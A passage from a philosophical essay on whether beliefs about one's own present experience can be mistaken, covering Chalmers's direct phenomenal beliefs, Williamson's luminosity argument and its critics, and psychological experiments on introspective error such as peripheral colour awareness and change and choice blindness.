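Because Gertler makes this claim only about some judgements, examples of mistakes cannot refute it. Similarly, the fact that people get sums wrong does not show that nobody ever knows a mathematical truth by reasoning. She also does not think a belief is justified just because it is guaranteed to be true. If an evil genius controlled a man's thoughts and made him believe that an evil genius was controlling them, his belief would have to be true, but it would not be knowledge.

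She suggests that readers pinch themselves gently, attend to the feeling and judge that *this* quality is present. Even if they have good reason to suspect that a mad scientist is causing the feeling, their judgement will still be justified. The same suspicion would undermine their belief that there is a table in front of them.

Eric Schwitzgebel, a critic of introspection, objects that what we are inclined to believe about an experience can differ from what it is like. Gertler accepts this and recommends caution. A guest at a party may be inclined to believe that a man across the room is drinking a martini. If she is more careful, she will believe only that he is holding a martini glass, or just that someone is holding something. In the same way, a careful person looking at a speckled hen will not judge that she is having an experience of forty-eight speckles. When Gertler applies this caution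 to the feeling of a pinch, she finds it nearly impossible to doubt that her experience has the quality it seems to have. She infers that her judgement seems to come entirely from the experience and not from assumptions she could suspend.

This inference is the weakest part of her case. Alston's religious fanatics could not doubt the tenets of their sect, even though those tenets rested on many assumptions. Gertler might find her judgement hard to doubt because the experience alone determines it, or because it depends on an assumption too familiar for her to notice. Still, caution removes some sources of error, and her theory requires only that it sometimes removes all of them.

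### Whether the guarantee is empty

Chalmers's thesis may seem trivially true, in the way that it is trivially true that no lucky guess is false. He agrees that the thesis is more or less true by definition, and says the substantial claim is that people have direct phenomenal beliefs. This reply is not quite enough, because people also make lucky guesses, and guessing is still a poor way to find things out.

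Chalmers recognizes that if people often went through the same mental steps as the man with the honey and ended up with the wrong concept, "direct phenomenal belief" would just be a name for the cases that turned out well. He thinks the steps fail only when, as with Nancy, the person does not single out any quality. This claim is substantive, because singling something out does not usually guarantee describing it correctly, as the birdwatcher's sparrow shows. Chalmers defends the claim with cases such as the ice, though he does not regard it as settled.

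Goldstick shows that trying to make beliefs about pain infallible by definition alone can rule out one kind of error but leave another possible. If we decide that nothing counts as pain unless the person is aware of it, nobody can be in pain without noticing, but a person might still believe that he is in pain when he is not. If we decide instead that an immediate impression of pain is enough for pain, a person who believes that he is in pain must be right, but he could still be wrong in believing that he is not.

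Goldstick describes a case where scientists disagreed over how to use the word "pain". At Anzio in the Second World War, a very high proportion of badly wounded soldiers said they had no pain, or too little to want medication. They were clear-headed, many had received no narcotics, and they complained as vigorously as anyone about a clumsily inserted needle. Some theorists said that the men had the pain and merely failed to react to it, but the psychologist Ronald Melzack and the neurologist K. L. Casey preferred to say that they felt no pain from their wounds. On Goldstick's view, the ordinary word could allow either description, but choosing one would not tell us what the soldiers' experience was like.

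A different complaint is that "this taste is T" means no more than "this is like this". *Introspection and Belief* (Caporuscio, 2021) distinguishes infallible introspective beliefs, such as "I am feeling this", from informative ones, which people form in much the same way as beliefs about the weather. Chalmers rejects the complaint because "this is this" is true of almost anything, whereas Mary's belief would be false if she were experiencing green. She can also use her concept R to believe, perhaps wrongly, that her sister is having the same kind of experience.

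Some philosophers hold that having a concept requires being able to use it on more than one occasion. Ross (2016), in *Illusionism and the Epistemological Problems Facing Phenomenal Realism*, notes that by this standard a direct phenomenal concept is not a concept, because it lasts only as long as the person attends to the experience. Chalmers answers that someone could surely form a new concept moments before dying. He requires only that a concept be true of some things and false of others. If Chalmers is right, Wittgenstein's diarist could have a concept of his sensation today even if he could not recognise it tomorrow.

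This shows that the belief has content, but it may be of little use to the man with the fever. He wants to infer from the honey's bitter taste that he still has a fever. To do so, he must connect T with the idea of bitterness that he already had. On Chalmers's account, he can infer that this taste is bitter from two beliefs, that this taste is T and that T is bitterness. Only the first is infallible, so he can still make any mistake in the second that he could have made about whether the taste is bitter. He also cannot tell his doctor about the first belief, because "bitter" gets its public meaning from the things that usually taste bitter, and no public word means just what T does.

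### If there are no such qualities

Without phenomenal qualities, there would be nothing for these beliefs to contain. Illusionists, including the philosopher Keith Frankish, think that introspection represents experience as having such qualities, but that nothing really has them. *Quining qualia again. Ten reasons* describes introspection as selection, interpretation and reconstruction. It cites Thomas Metzinger's explanation that people think introspection is more direct than it is because they cannot represent the processes that produce its contents. This might explain people's confidence if phenomenal qualities did not exist, but it does not show that they don't.

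Chalmers imagines a zombie, a physical duplicate of Mary who has no experiences. She would exclaim over the tomato exactly as Mary does, but on his account her concept would be empty, and her belief would be false or without content. Illusionists reply that a creature has a rich inner life if its introspection represents it as having one, so the zombie's inner life would be as rich as Mary's.

Ross, who defends illusionism, argues that error is a problem for realists. If phenomenal qualities are real, the facts about them do not depend on anyone's beliefs. Ross infers that people must be able to be wrong about them, however closely they attend, and doubts that realists can give a convincing example of such an error. Chalmers at first called Nancy's experience a "veridical", or accurate, experience of a square with two shades. But the shades of the square do not settle what her experience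 is like, and the square seems to her to have a single shade. Ross notes that Chalmers dropped "veridical" when he republished the passage in 2010, and argues that this left Chalmers no grounds for calling her experience uneven.

Something can be real without our beliefs about it being open to error. Augustine's existence is real and does not depend on his beliefs, yet he cannot falsely believe that he exists. On Chalmers's account, the man's belief about the taste of the honey depends on the taste, not the other way around. Ross says that a belief only represents an experience and that representations can always misrepresent. Chalmers denies this for direct phenomenal beliefs, so an objection to his view cannot just assume it.

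Ross's argument about Nancy is stronger. If Nancy looked again and noticed two shades, the closer attention might have changed her experience. If there is no reason to think she was wrong, Chalmers loses his only clear example of how the procedure can fail, and infallibility looks more plausible.

Ross holds that we have no knowledge of phenomenal qualities, because there is nothing against which to measure the accuracy of beliefs about them. Such beliefs would then avoid error much as a groan does, since a groan makes no claim that could be wrong. Chalmers offers more than this, but only if phenomenal realism is true, which he assumes here without argument.

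### Guaranteed truths that one should not believe

Willard-Kyle, in *Against the Doctrine of Infallibility*, argues against the seemingly obvious principle that someone may believe something if she knows she could not be wrong in believing it. He admits that the principle handles some cases well. Suppose a woman knows that a friendly demon will make a coin land whichever way she believes it will. She has no evidence for heads or tails, but it seems that she may believe either, since she knows she will be right.

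His counterexample uses an invented term. A belief is "besmirched" if there is anything at all wrong with holding it, however slight. Suppose the woman clearly remembers locking her front door, and has no reason to doubt it. The argument then runs:

1. If she thinks that there is something wrong with one of her beliefs and still holds it, that belief is at least slightly the worse for it.
2. So if she believes that her belief about the door is besmirched, it is besmirched.
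3. So she cannot falsely believe that it is besmirched, and she can know this.
4. But she should not believe it, because she would be spoiling a perfectly good belief for no reason.

One might question step 1. If her criticism is groundless, perhaps only the criticism is at fault, since her belief about the door still rests on the same clear memory. Willard-Kyle answers that the two beliefs would at least fit badly together. He can then change the example so that she believes it is problematic for her beliefs as a whole to include the one about the door. This seems a good answer, except to someone who thinks that only truth matters in a belief and who would therefore say that she has gained a true belief and lost nothing.

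Willard-Kyle finds no easy way to repair the principle. Excluding beliefs that make themselves true would rule out "I am thinking", which is a clear example of a belief one may hold. We could instead require that the person would have to be wrong if she believed the opposite. That keeps "I exist" and excludes the belief about besmirching, but it also excludes the belief that the coin will land heads, because with the demon's help she would have been right about tails too.

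Believing that this taste is T does no harm to the feverish man's other beliefs, so he may be entitled to believe it. But if Willard-Kyle is right, the guarantee of truth is not enough to entitle him. Chalmers agrees that it is not enough, because the guarantee is little help to someone who, like the coin-tossing pupil, cannot tell which beliefs have it. He therefore holds that the man's acquaintance with the taste is what justifies his belief.

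## Whether one can always tell how things appear

Infallibility protects people from error about how things appear to them, but not from ignorance. Suppose a man cannot believe that a drink tastes sweet to him unless it tastes strongly sweet. He could never falsely believe that a drink tastes sweet to him, but he could not know when one tastes faintly sweet. Conversely, a woman might be able to know about every pain she has, just by paying attention, and still sometimes believe she is in pain when she is only frightened.

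Pain is luminous if, whenever a person has it, she is in a position to know that she has it. Williamson (1996) argued that hardly any condition is luminous, and his book *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) made the argument famous. By "in a position to know" he means that no obstacle prevents the person from knowing, so she will know if she does what she can to find out. A footballer who notices only after the final whistle that his ankle hurts is therefore not a counterexample to the claim that pain is luminous, provided he could have noticed earlier by attending to it.

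Philosophers who base knowledge on appearances need luminosity, or something close to it, as well as infallibility, because nobody can use a fact about how things appear as a premise without being able to know it.

### The speckled hen

A visitor to a farm glances once at a hen that has 48 speckles on the side facing her. The hen looks to her as if it has many speckles, but it does not seem to look as if it has exactly 48 rather than 47 or 49. If someone asked her for the number, she could only guess. A. J. Ayer held that a person who sees a hen is directly aware of a speckled appearance, and Gilbert Ryle asked him how many speckles that appearance had.

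Ayer answered that if the visitor cannot count the speckles, the appearance has no definite number of them, although the hen does. Jackson later said much the same. On this view the visitor has missed nothing, because the appearance had no number to miss. But if an appearance is a kind of object, as Ayer thought, it is odd for it to contain many speckles and no particular number of them. Chisholm compared this to saying that something will happen in 1943 but not in any month of that year.

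The oddity disappears if an appearance is more like a description than an object. A newspaper can report that dozens of people came to a meeting without reporting how many. One drawback is that a single glance then gives the visitor only vague knowledge of the hen, but this seems acceptable because people learn little more than that from a glance. A less obvious drawback is that some appearances are definite. A hen with three speckles looks to have exactly three. Somewhere between three and 48 speckles, hens stop looking as if they have an exact number, and the visitor may be unable to say where. If she sees a hen with seven speckles and is unsure whether it looked to have exactly seven, there may again be something about the appearance that she cannot tell.

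The other answer is that the appearance did have 48 speckles and the visitor failed to notice the number. Chisholm thought the difficulty was instead "that we are unable to make a reliable judgment about what we do notice." She may see every speckle clearly and still be unable to say how many there are. Counting would not help much, because she would be counting the speckles on the hen over several glances, not those in the appearance she had at first.

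This answer is a problem for a theory on which an experience justifies any belief that matches it. If the visitor guesses that the hen looks to have 48 speckles, her belief matches her experience as well as the belief that a three-speckled hen looks to have three. Yet only the belief about three is justified. The obvious explanation is that she can reliably recognise three speckles at a glance but not 48, and Ernest Sosa has used the hen to argue for an account of this kind. But people are also reliable about hens themselves, so if reliability is what justifies beliefs, beliefs about appearances are much less special.

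Ayer's answer therefore seems to concede less. A philosopher who accepts it can give up the claim that people can always know whether "it looks to have 48 speckles" is true, but keep that claim for coarser descriptions, such as "it looks to have many speckles" or "I feel cold". Williamson argues against the claim even for these coarser descriptions.

### A morning of slowly getting warmer

A woman wakes at dawn feeling freezing. She warms up so slowly that she notices no difference from one millisecond to the next, and by noon she feels hot. All morning she thinks about nothing except whether she feels cold. If dawn is at six, there are 21.6 million milliseconds before noon. Moment 0 is dawn and moment n is noon. Let Cᵢ mean that she feels cold at moment i, and Kᵢ that she knows at moment i that she feels cold.

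1. Suppose that feeling cold is luminous. Then whenever she feels cold, she is in a position to know it.
2. She is doing all she can to decide whether she feels cold, so whenever she is in a position to know it, she does know it. Together with step 1, this gives Cᵢ → Kᵢ.
3. If she knows at one moment that she feels cold, then she feels cold a millisecond later: Kᵢ → Cᵢ₊₁.
4. She feels cold at dawn: C₀.
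5. By steps 1 and 2, she knows at dawn that she feels cold. By step 3, she therefore feels cold a millisecond later: C₁.
6. Repeating this for every millisecond of the morning gives Cₙ, so she feels cold at noon.
7. But she does not feel cold at noon.

One of the premises must be false, and Williamson concludes that it is luminosity. Steps 4 and 7 only describe the morning. Step 2 moves from being able to know something to knowing it, and one might object that nobody can decide anything in a millisecond. Berker's *Luminosity Regained* removes this worry by allowing more time between the moments and having the person's feeling change in small jumps, so that it stays constant while she judges it.

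That leaves luminosity and step 3, the margin-for-error premise. Luminosity implies that if she feels cold, she knows at that moment that she does. The margin-for-error premise implies that if she knows she feels cold at one moment, she still feels cold at the next. Either could be true without the other. As Weatherson (2004) points out in *Luminous Margins*, together they imply that if she feels cold at one moment, she also feels cold at the next, so a feeling of cold could never fade away.

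Williamson supports the margin premise by arguing that knowledge must be safe from error, meaning that the person could not easily have been wrong. Berker gives the example of someone who believes out of pessimism that his lottery ticket will lose. Even if it does lose, he did not know that it would, because the balls might have bounced slightly differently and the ticket won, and he would still have believed that it would lose. Similarly, if the woman stops feeling cold a millisecond from now, her present belief that she feels cold seems too close to error to be knowledge.

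The argument allows that she usually knows how she feels. At dawn she knows that she is cold, and perhaps she fails to know it only shortly before the feeling ends. The argument does not depend on anything special about cold, and Williamson also applied it to pain, which can subside gradually, and to cases where it looks to someone as though there is a purple patch ahead. If he is right, it can look that way to a person who is not in a position to know that it does.

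### Whether feeling and belief can come apart

Berker accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that knowledge must be safe, but he denies that the margin premise follows. Safety requires only that the woman has no *false belief* in similar situations. If she stops believing that she feels cold the moment she stops feeling cold, she has no false belief a millisecond later. One could rule this out by claiming that whenever she believes she feels cold, she also believes it at the next moment, but that would imply that she still believes it at noon. This claim makes the same mistake as the paradox of the heap, where removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else.

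Many of those who think feelings are luminous also think that feelings are tied to beliefs about them, as on the accounts where the belief contains the experience. Such a tie would explain how her belief that she feels cold could end exactly when the feeling does, which might otherwise seem incredible. If she were judging whether the air outside was below ten degrees, her belief could end at exactly the right moment only by luck. Berker needs only a weak tie, on which a person who has done all she can to decide whether she feels cold believes that she does only if it is true. This is infallibility, restricted to people who have considered the matter carefully. Berker objects that Williamson has to assume it is false, although his opponents believe it.

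Berker also gives a reason to expect some tie between beliefs and experience. Sosa once imagined a man whose beliefs are wildly at odds with his experience. He believes that he has a splitting headache when he has none, and that he sees a black cube of coal when his experience is of a round white snowball. Berker thinks no such person could exist, but admits that this does not show the tie is tight enough to keep a person's beliefs correct to the millisecond.

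Williamson also used degrees of confidence to support the margin premise. Just after she stops feeling cold, the woman may no longer believe that she feels cold, but she is still nearly as confident of it as she was. That confidence is now misplaced, so Williamson concludes that her earlier belief was not reliable enough to be knowledge.

To test this, Berker invents a unit of felt cold, the freezon. The woman feels 50 freezons of cold at dawn and −50 at noon, and her confidence that she feels cold follows her feeling exactly:

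confidence = (freezons + 50) ÷ 100

Suppose that feeling cold means feeling more than 30 freezons, and that believing something means having more than 0.8 confidence in it.

| Moment | Freezons | Confidence | Believes she feels cold | Feels cold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dawn | 50 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Just before the boundary | 30.01 | 0.8001 | Yes | Yes |
| Just after the boundary | 29.99 | 0.7999 | No | No |
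| Noon | −50 | 0 | No | No |

By Williamson's standard, she does not know that she feels cold just before the boundary, because just afterwards she is almost as confident that she feels cold when she no longer does. Berker finds this absurd, since her beliefs could hardly be more reliable. She would meet the standard only if her confidence dropped suddenly at the boundary. But a warning light that turns red when a room gets too hot can be reliable even if it changes colour gradually.

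Srinivasan (2013), in *Are We Luminous?*, defends both ways of supporting the margin premise. She agrees that the woman's belief might in fact stop at the right moment. But safety also concerns what could easily have happened, and people tend to believe the same things in very similar situations. Someone who sees a jar of 1,000 marbles and believes that it holds a lot of marbles is disposed to believe the same of a jar of 999. Similarly, the woman could easily have believed for another millisecond that she felt cold. Berker had objected that enough small steps of this kind would lead to a possible person who feels extremely hot and believes that she feels cold. Srinivasan replies that there could be such a person, for instance someone whose philosophical theory makes her distrust her inclinations to judge how she feels.

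As Srinivasan says, this defence works only if feeling and belief are not tied, so she relies on confidence against those who think they are. She first questions whether Berker's woman is as reliable as he claims, using the example of Henry, who watches glasses fill with water. His confidence that a glass is at least half full always equals the proportion that is full. When the glass is a fifth full, he is still 20 per cent confident that it is at least half full, though anybody can see that it is not. He is therefore a poor judge of how full a glass is, even though all his beliefs are true.

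Henrietta is a better judge. She watches glasses drain and believes that a glass is at least half empty once she is 80 per cent confident of it. She has almost no confidence until the glass is nearly half empty, and reaches 80 per cent exactly when it is half empty. Srinivasan doubts that Henrietta *knows* at that point that the glass is at least half empty, because a moment earlier she was 79 per cent confident of it when it was false. Srinivasan relies on the view that confidence is readiness to act on a claim. On that view, Henrietta would sometimes have acted on a falsehood.

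In Srinivasan's last example, Mirra looks at a row of real barns with a row of fake ones behind it. She needs 70 per cent confidence to believe something. She is 70 per cent confident that the front row is made up of barns and 69 per cent confident that the back row is. It sounds odd to say she knows that the front row is made up of barns, but it would sound odd even if there were no fakes, because we rarely say that people know things of which they are only 70 per cent confident. So the example does not clearly show that her confidence about the fakes deprives her of knowledge.

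Neither side has a decisive case about confidence. Srinivasan is right that Henry's matching percentages are not a model of reliability. She is also right that many accounts of the tie were designed to secure luminosity, so they do not independently support it. Berker can still reasonably hold that Henrietta, who never has a false belief about glasses, knows when one is half empty. Srinivasan accepts that feeling cold could be luminous for a creature whose confidence dropped suddenly at the boundary. She doubts that people are like this, but neither she nor Berker tests this claim about human psychology.

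Berker adds that even if Williamson is right about *knowledge*, the woman may always be justified in believing that she feels cold when she does. A man may be justified in believing that his book is on his desk at home even though a burglar has just taken it, so justified beliefs do not need to be safe. Most philosophers who now defend foundations of this kind are concerned with justification, so they can accept Williamson's conclusion without giving up much. *Luminous enough for a cognitive home* (Fumerton, 2009) likewise defends the view that a person's inner life is a special sort of foundation.

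### Knowing what one believes

De Rizzo (2025) argues in *Luminous, Ergo Bright Beliefs* that believing may be luminous even if feeling cold is not. On this view, a woman could always know whether she *believes* that she feels cold. The claim matters for statements that use "seems" epistemically, since these depend on what the speaker believes.

Williamson has a separate argument that people do not always know what they know, and De Rizzo first shows that it does not carry over to belief. Mr Magoo looks from his window at a tree that is 666 inches tall. He knows that it is not 1 inch tall. He also knows that his eyesight is too poor for him to know that it is not 1 inch tall if it is 2 inches tall. If he always knew what he knew, he could work out that the tree is not 2 inches tall, and then that it is not 3. After 665 such steps he would know that it is not 666 inches tall, which is impossible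 because that is its height. If we replace knowledge with belief throughout, Magoo ends up falsely believing that the tree is not 666 inches tall, which is possible.

The argument from the cold morning needs a different answer. De Rizzo starts from the idea that people find out what they believe by considering the world. When a person is asked whether she believes it will rain, she thinks about the weather rather than her own mind. Her confidence that she believes something may therefore depend on her confidence that it is true, and De Rizzo suggests two ways it might.

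On one model, a person is fully confident that she believes something if her confidence in it is high enough, and otherwise has no confidence that she believes it. When her confidence in it falls below that threshold, her confidence that she believes it drops at once from 1 to 0, so she is not left with misplaced confidence that she still believes it. De Rizzo illustrates this with someone who sees a distant figure approaching and suddenly recognises him as Timothy Williamson. But in this example, it is confidence that the man *is* Williamson that jumps. The example does not show that a person's confidence about her own belief would jump if the belief faded slowly, as it does on the cold morning.

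On the other model, the two confidences are always equal. De Rizzo compares this to a thermometer in a warming liquid and a device that displays the thermometer's reading. An imminent change in the reading does not make the device unreliable, since its display will change too. He concludes that demanding safety is pointless here. But the display gives a new figure each time, while the woman keeps asking herself the same yes-or-no question. Her case is more like a lamp that is supposed to show whether the reading is above 20 degrees. Equal confidence also has Henry's fault. Someone who is 50 per cent confident that it will rain should be fairly sure that she does *not* believe it will, not 50 per cent confident that she does.

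De Rizzo's sudden-drop model would answer the argument if people's minds worked that way, but whether they do remains an open question. He cites psychological research in which how well people tell stimuli apart correlates with how well they judge their own answers. He treats this only as indirect evidence for his models and does not claim to have proved that belief is luminous.

### Near the boundary

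Williamson's conclusion is about knowledge, so it does not in itself show that anyone has ever had a false belief about feeling cold. Srinivasan's argument from dispositions, however, is relevant to infallibility. If the woman could easily have gone on believing that she felt cold for a millisecond after she stopped feeling cold, then that belief is fallible, even without examples like the surgeon or the red-hot poker. But the argument assumes that what someone feels can differ from what she believes she feels, so it will not persuade anyone who denies this.

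The argument from confidence is compatible with infallibility. It allows that the woman could never falsely believe that she feels cold, but implies that in the last moments of feeling cold she does not know that she does. She would then have a belief that could not be false but was not knowledge, like the pupil who forms a belief about Goldbach's conjecture by tossing a coin, though her grounds would be far better than the pupil's.

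To avoid error, a person who feels cold must never go on believing that she feels cold after the feeling ends. She could manage this by dropping the belief well before then, but for a while she would feel cold without believing it. To avoid both error and ignorance, she would have to stop believing it at exactly the moment the feeling ended, however slowly the morning warmed up. Anyone who claims that ordinary beliefs about feeling cold match the feeling this exactly needs to explain why they do.

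One way to avoid the problem is to stop calling the feeling "cold". Duncan, in *What It's Like To Have a Cognitive Home*, accepts Williamson's conclusion about feeling cold but exempts beliefs of the form "I feel thus", which contain the feeling itself. Barz, in *Luminosity Guaranteed*, argues that such beliefs are safe even by the standard of confidence. But "I feel thus" doesn't settle whether the woman still feels cold, which is what she was trying to decide.

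The man with the fever faces the same choice as he recovers and the honey tastes less and less bitter to him. If he says "It seems bitter to me" only while the taste is strong, he is unlikely to be wrong, but he will not say so during the part of the afternoon when it seems faintly bitter.

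## Experiments on mistakes about one's own experience

Psychologists have run many experiments in which people turn out to be wrong about their own minds, and philosophers often cite these experiments against infallibility. An experiment counts directly against infallibility only if someone in it has a false belief about a present appearance. Suppose a woman looks at her front door and says that it looks green to her. She adds that it looked green to her yesterday, that she would notice at once if somebody repainted it, and that she bought the house because of that door. Her additions concern a past appearance, a general capacity and the reasons for a choice, and she could be wrong about all of these even if nobody can be wrong about how a door looks to them now.

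### Schwitzgebel's case against introspection

Philosophers who reject infallibility have mostly cited small mistakes, or mistakes that people make when terrified or when a surgeon applies an electrode. Schwitzgebel (2007), in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, argued that people also make gross mistakes about the most basic features of their current experience, even when they are calm and have plenty of time to reflect. He does not want to give up introspection, which he thinks people need, but he thinks most people do it badly.

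His best example is the clarity of vision. People sitting at a desk tend to say that a fairly wide area of it, perhaps a square foot, looks sharp all at once. But the eye picks out fine detail only in a central region one or two degrees across, about the size of a thumbnail at arm's length. The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested a test in which a person draws a playing card without looking at it, fixes her eyes on a point straight ahead, and slowly brings the card in from the side. Most people are astonished at how near the centre it must come before they can tell a jack from a queen. *Resolution limit of the eye* reports a similar decline, with resolution ten degrees from the centre 2.3 times worse for grey patterns and nearly five times worse for red and green ones.

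Schwitzgebel accepts that the card shows only that people are wrong about a capacity. The desk might still *look* sharp all over, because memory and general knowledge might fill in what the eyes miss. So he asked people to let their eyes wander over the cover of a book while thinking about how the rest of the cover looked. Most of them concluded that only a tiny, shifting area was ever clear, and that they had been wrong before. He suspects that they had gone wrong by looking at the stapler and then the pen, finding each one clear, and concluding that both were clear at once.

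These conversations were informal, and Schwitzgebel had a strong opinion on the matter. He hopes he did not browbeat anyone, but he points out that it hardly matters if he did, because anyone he talked into a false opinion is wrong about their experience now instead of having been wrong earlier.

This reply works only if the two opinions conflict, and they may not. In *What is visible across the visual field?*, Haun (2021) built a computer model of how people's sensitivity to contrast and colour varies with distance from the centre of gaze, and applied it to photographs of natural scenes. Apart from the coarser scale at the edges, he found no large qualitative difference in colourfulness or sharpness between the centre and the periphery. A poster across the street can look perfectly sharp even if nobody could read its small print from there. In the same way, someone who says the whole desk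 looks sharp may be right, and so may someone who says only a small part of it shows fine detail. Haun's model estimates what information the visual system has, which is not quite the same as how the desk looks, so it does not prove that the first opinion was true, but it does make people's admissions of error less convincing.

Schwitzgebel's examples from emotion are harder to assess. His wife remarks that he seems angry about having to do the dishes again. He sincerely considers whether he is, finds no anger, and denies it. He says he is usually wrong on these occasions, because she reads his face better than he introspects. One could object that a man in a domestic quarrel is not a calm observer. In a revised version of the essay, a book chapter also titled *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, he answered that we cannot insist on reflecting coolly whenever the subject is our emotions.

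A more serious difficulty is that people can be angry without feeling angry. If Schwitzgebel's anger consisted only of a clenched jaw and a readiness to snap, he was wrong to deny that he was angry but right about how he felt. He doubts that this explains all such mistakes, and he is probably right. But his wife judged by his face, which could look the same whether he felt anger and overlooked it or felt none.

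Schwitzgebel also asks whether joy always feels the same, or is sometimes in the head and sometimes in the chest. Most people hesitate over this question, though they can say at once how many wheels a car has. Because the question is about joy in general, the answer depends on memory, but many people are still unsure when they consider only the emotion they have at the moment. He thinks that whether someone errs or hesitates is mostly a matter of temperament, and that introspection fails either way, just as a secretary is unreliable whether he botches his work or neglects it. That is a reasonable view of whether introspection is useful, but someone who hesitates has no false belief, so hesitation is not evidence against infallibility.

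Memory is less of a problem when people disagree about thinking. In 2002 a group of philosophers of mind spent a week in Santa Cruz discussing, among other things, whether thinking has a feel of its own, beyond any images, inner speech and emotions that accompany it. At the end, seventeen said that it does and eight said that it does not. Unless the two groups had very different kinds of experience, either the eight missed an experience they had all week or the seventeen invented a whole category of experience. Schwitzgebel finds such a difference hard to believe among people so alike in behaviour and physiology. He compares experience to feet, which vary from person to person but all have skin on the outside and bones inside.

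Perhaps the philosophers only classified the same experience differently. When someone suddenly understands a difficult sentence, one philosopher might call the experience a feeling of relief and familiarity, and another the feel of thought itself. A vote cannot rule out this explanation, though Schwitzgebel finds it less tempting when he tries the exercise.

Mental images raise a similar problem. A man may report picturing the Taj Mahal with every arch and spire well defined at once. Psychologists have found little correlation between how people describe their imagery and how well they perform tasks that seem to require it, such as rotating a shape in the mind. Some of these people may have misjudged their images, but the result would be the same if everyone described their images correctly and some solved the tasks by reasoning about corners and angles.

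### Whether introspection changes the experience

One reply to Schwitzgebel is that examining an experience may change it. The desk may have looked sharp all over until she started thinking about its edges, and sharp only in the middle after that, in which case she was right both times.

Schwitzgebel objects that if this reply is right, the woman must be wrong to think she was mistaken earlier, and she must have missed a large change in her own experience. People who report a wide area of clarity should also see more detail there while they introspect, which he doubts. People who look back on an experience that has just ended disagree just as much, although their introspection comes too late to alter it. Finally, if introspection changes experience, we can learn little from it about what experience is like the rest of the time.

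These are good reasons not to use the reply to defend introspection in general, but they are weaker objections to infallibility. If the woman is wrong about how the desk looked a minute ago, her mistake is about the past, and so is a mistake about an experience that has just ended. A philosopher who claims infallibility only for beliefs about present appearances can accept all this, but must also accept that such beliefs are a poor basis for a science of the mind.

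### Colour at the edge of vision

*The limits of color awareness during active, real-world vision* (Cohen, Botch and Robertson, 2020) reports a much better controlled test of how much people notice at the edges of what they see. In the study, 160 people wore virtual-reality headsets and each explored five filmed scenes, such as a symphony rehearsal, for 20 seconds per scene. The headset tracked their eyes, and in the last scene it slowly faded the colour from everything outside a circle around the point where they were looking. The circle moved with their gaze, so they saw colour wherever they looked. For the last eight seconds, everything outside the circle was grey.

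The researchers then asked participants four questions, from whether anything had seemed strange to whether they had noticed anything different about the colours. Only participants who answered no to all four, and confirmed this after seeing the effect again, counted as unaware. The researchers tested each circle size on 40 participants. With the smallest circle, which had a radius of 10 degrees and covered less than 5 per cent of the visual field, 30 per cent were unaware that the rest had turned grey. With radii of 17.5, 25 and 32.5 degrees, the figures were 50, 65 and 83 per cent. Every participant could see the effect clearly once the researchers pointed it out, so poor colour vision away from the centre of the visual field cannot be the whole explanation.

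Nobody asked these people, while the scene was grey, how its edges looked, so we can't conclude that they believed their surroundings looked colourful when they looked mostly grey. A participant's failure to notice anything has several possible explanations, and only some of them involve a false belief about a present appearance.

| How the edges looked to her | What she believed at the time | Was she wrong about how they looked? |
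|---|---|---|
| Grey | They looked coloured | Yes |
| Neither definitely grey nor definitely coloured | They looked coloured | Yes |
| Coloured, because her brain supplied the colour | They looked coloured | No, only about the display |
| Grey | Nothing in particular | No, she overlooked it |
| Grey | They looked grey, but she then forgot | No, only later, about the past |

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that an experiment like theirs may be unable, even in principle, to distinguish people who were never aware of the grey from people who forgot it or could not report it. They think forgetting is unlikely, because the change was so large and the questions came straight afterwards. This is a good reason to doubt the last row of the table, but it doesn't help us choose between the other rows.

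A second experiment relied less on memory. Twenty people who had already seen the effect watched for it and pressed a button when the edges lost their colour. The headset varied the size of the coloured circle until each person detected the loss about half the time. On average, this happened at a radius of about 37.5 degrees, out of a maximum of 45. So people missed some of the grey even when they were watching for it. But a person who didn't press the button may still have experienced colour at the edges, or may have misjudged an experience that had lost it.

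Researchers could improve the experiment by stopping the scene while the edges are grey and asking the participant how they look. However, the question would direct her attention to the edges, and everyone in the first experiment saw the grey once they attended to it. She would probably answer correctly, but about an experience that the question might have changed. If researchers asked after the scene had vanished, she would again have to answer from memory. They could instead look for activity in the parts of the brain that respond to colour, but they would first need to know which activity goes with an *experience* of colour, and they would have to learn that largely from what people report.

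Whether the brain supplies the missing colour is still an open question. *How Does Peripheral Vision Feel Rich?* leaves open whether people constantly reconstruct the edges of a scene from prior knowledge or do so only when it matters for what they are doing. In a follow-up from the same research group, *Predictive scene memory enhances peripheral color awareness during active vision*, Zivsak, Mynick and colleagues (2026) tested whether memory helps people notice colour at the edges of their vision. Twelve people studied several scenes in virtual reality. Later, they turned their heads to a view whose edges had no colour, six after seeing part of a familiar scene and six after seeing a blank grey image. Two of the first six noticed the missing colour, and none of the second six did.

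The abstract calls this difference significant, but with one critical trial per person, it means only that two people noticed in the first group and none in the other. If two of the twelve would have noticed regardless of group, both would end up in the first group by chance about 23 per cent of the time. The direction of the result is still interesting, because if memory simply filled in the missing colour, people who remembered the scene should have been *less* likely to notice that it had gone. The researchers suggest that memory also creates expectations, and that people notice when these are not met.

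### Capacities and reasons for choices

Change blindness is people's failure to notice large changes in what they see. *Change Blindness* (Simons and Ambinder, 2005) describes an experiment in which a stranger stopped a pedestrian to talk. Two people carrying a door then walked between the stranger and the pedestrian, and a different person took the stranger's place behind the door. About half of the pedestrians kept talking without noticing.

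Most people do not expect to miss changes in what they see. *Change blindness blindness* (Beck, Levin and Angelone, 2007) describes a 2000 study by Levin and colleagues in which people predicted 83 per cent success in detecting changes that only 11 per cent of participants in earlier experiments had detected. Some people in a later study remarked that changes would "just pop out". In their own experiment with 175 students, Beck and colleagues showed pictures of rooms in which one object turned into another. Students missed the change more often when they were not looking for one, especially in crowded scenes, but other students asked to predict the results did not expect this difference.

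These predictions are about a capacity, so a man who wrongly thinks he would notice a new face need not be wrong about how any face looks to him. The pedestrian may see both strangers clearly. Simons and Ambinder point out that noticing a change requires comparing what one sees now with what one saw before, and that this comparison can fail even if both views were complete. They cite an experiment in which people who had missed a change could still recognise the old and new objects more often than chance. If the pedestrian thinks the face in front of him looks the same as it did a moment ago, he may be right about how the present face looks and wrong about how the earlier one looked.

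In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues found a similar effect with people's choices, which they called choice blindness. They showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive one. Sometimes the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked the person why they had chosen it. People detected only a minority of the swaps, and some explained their choice by features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

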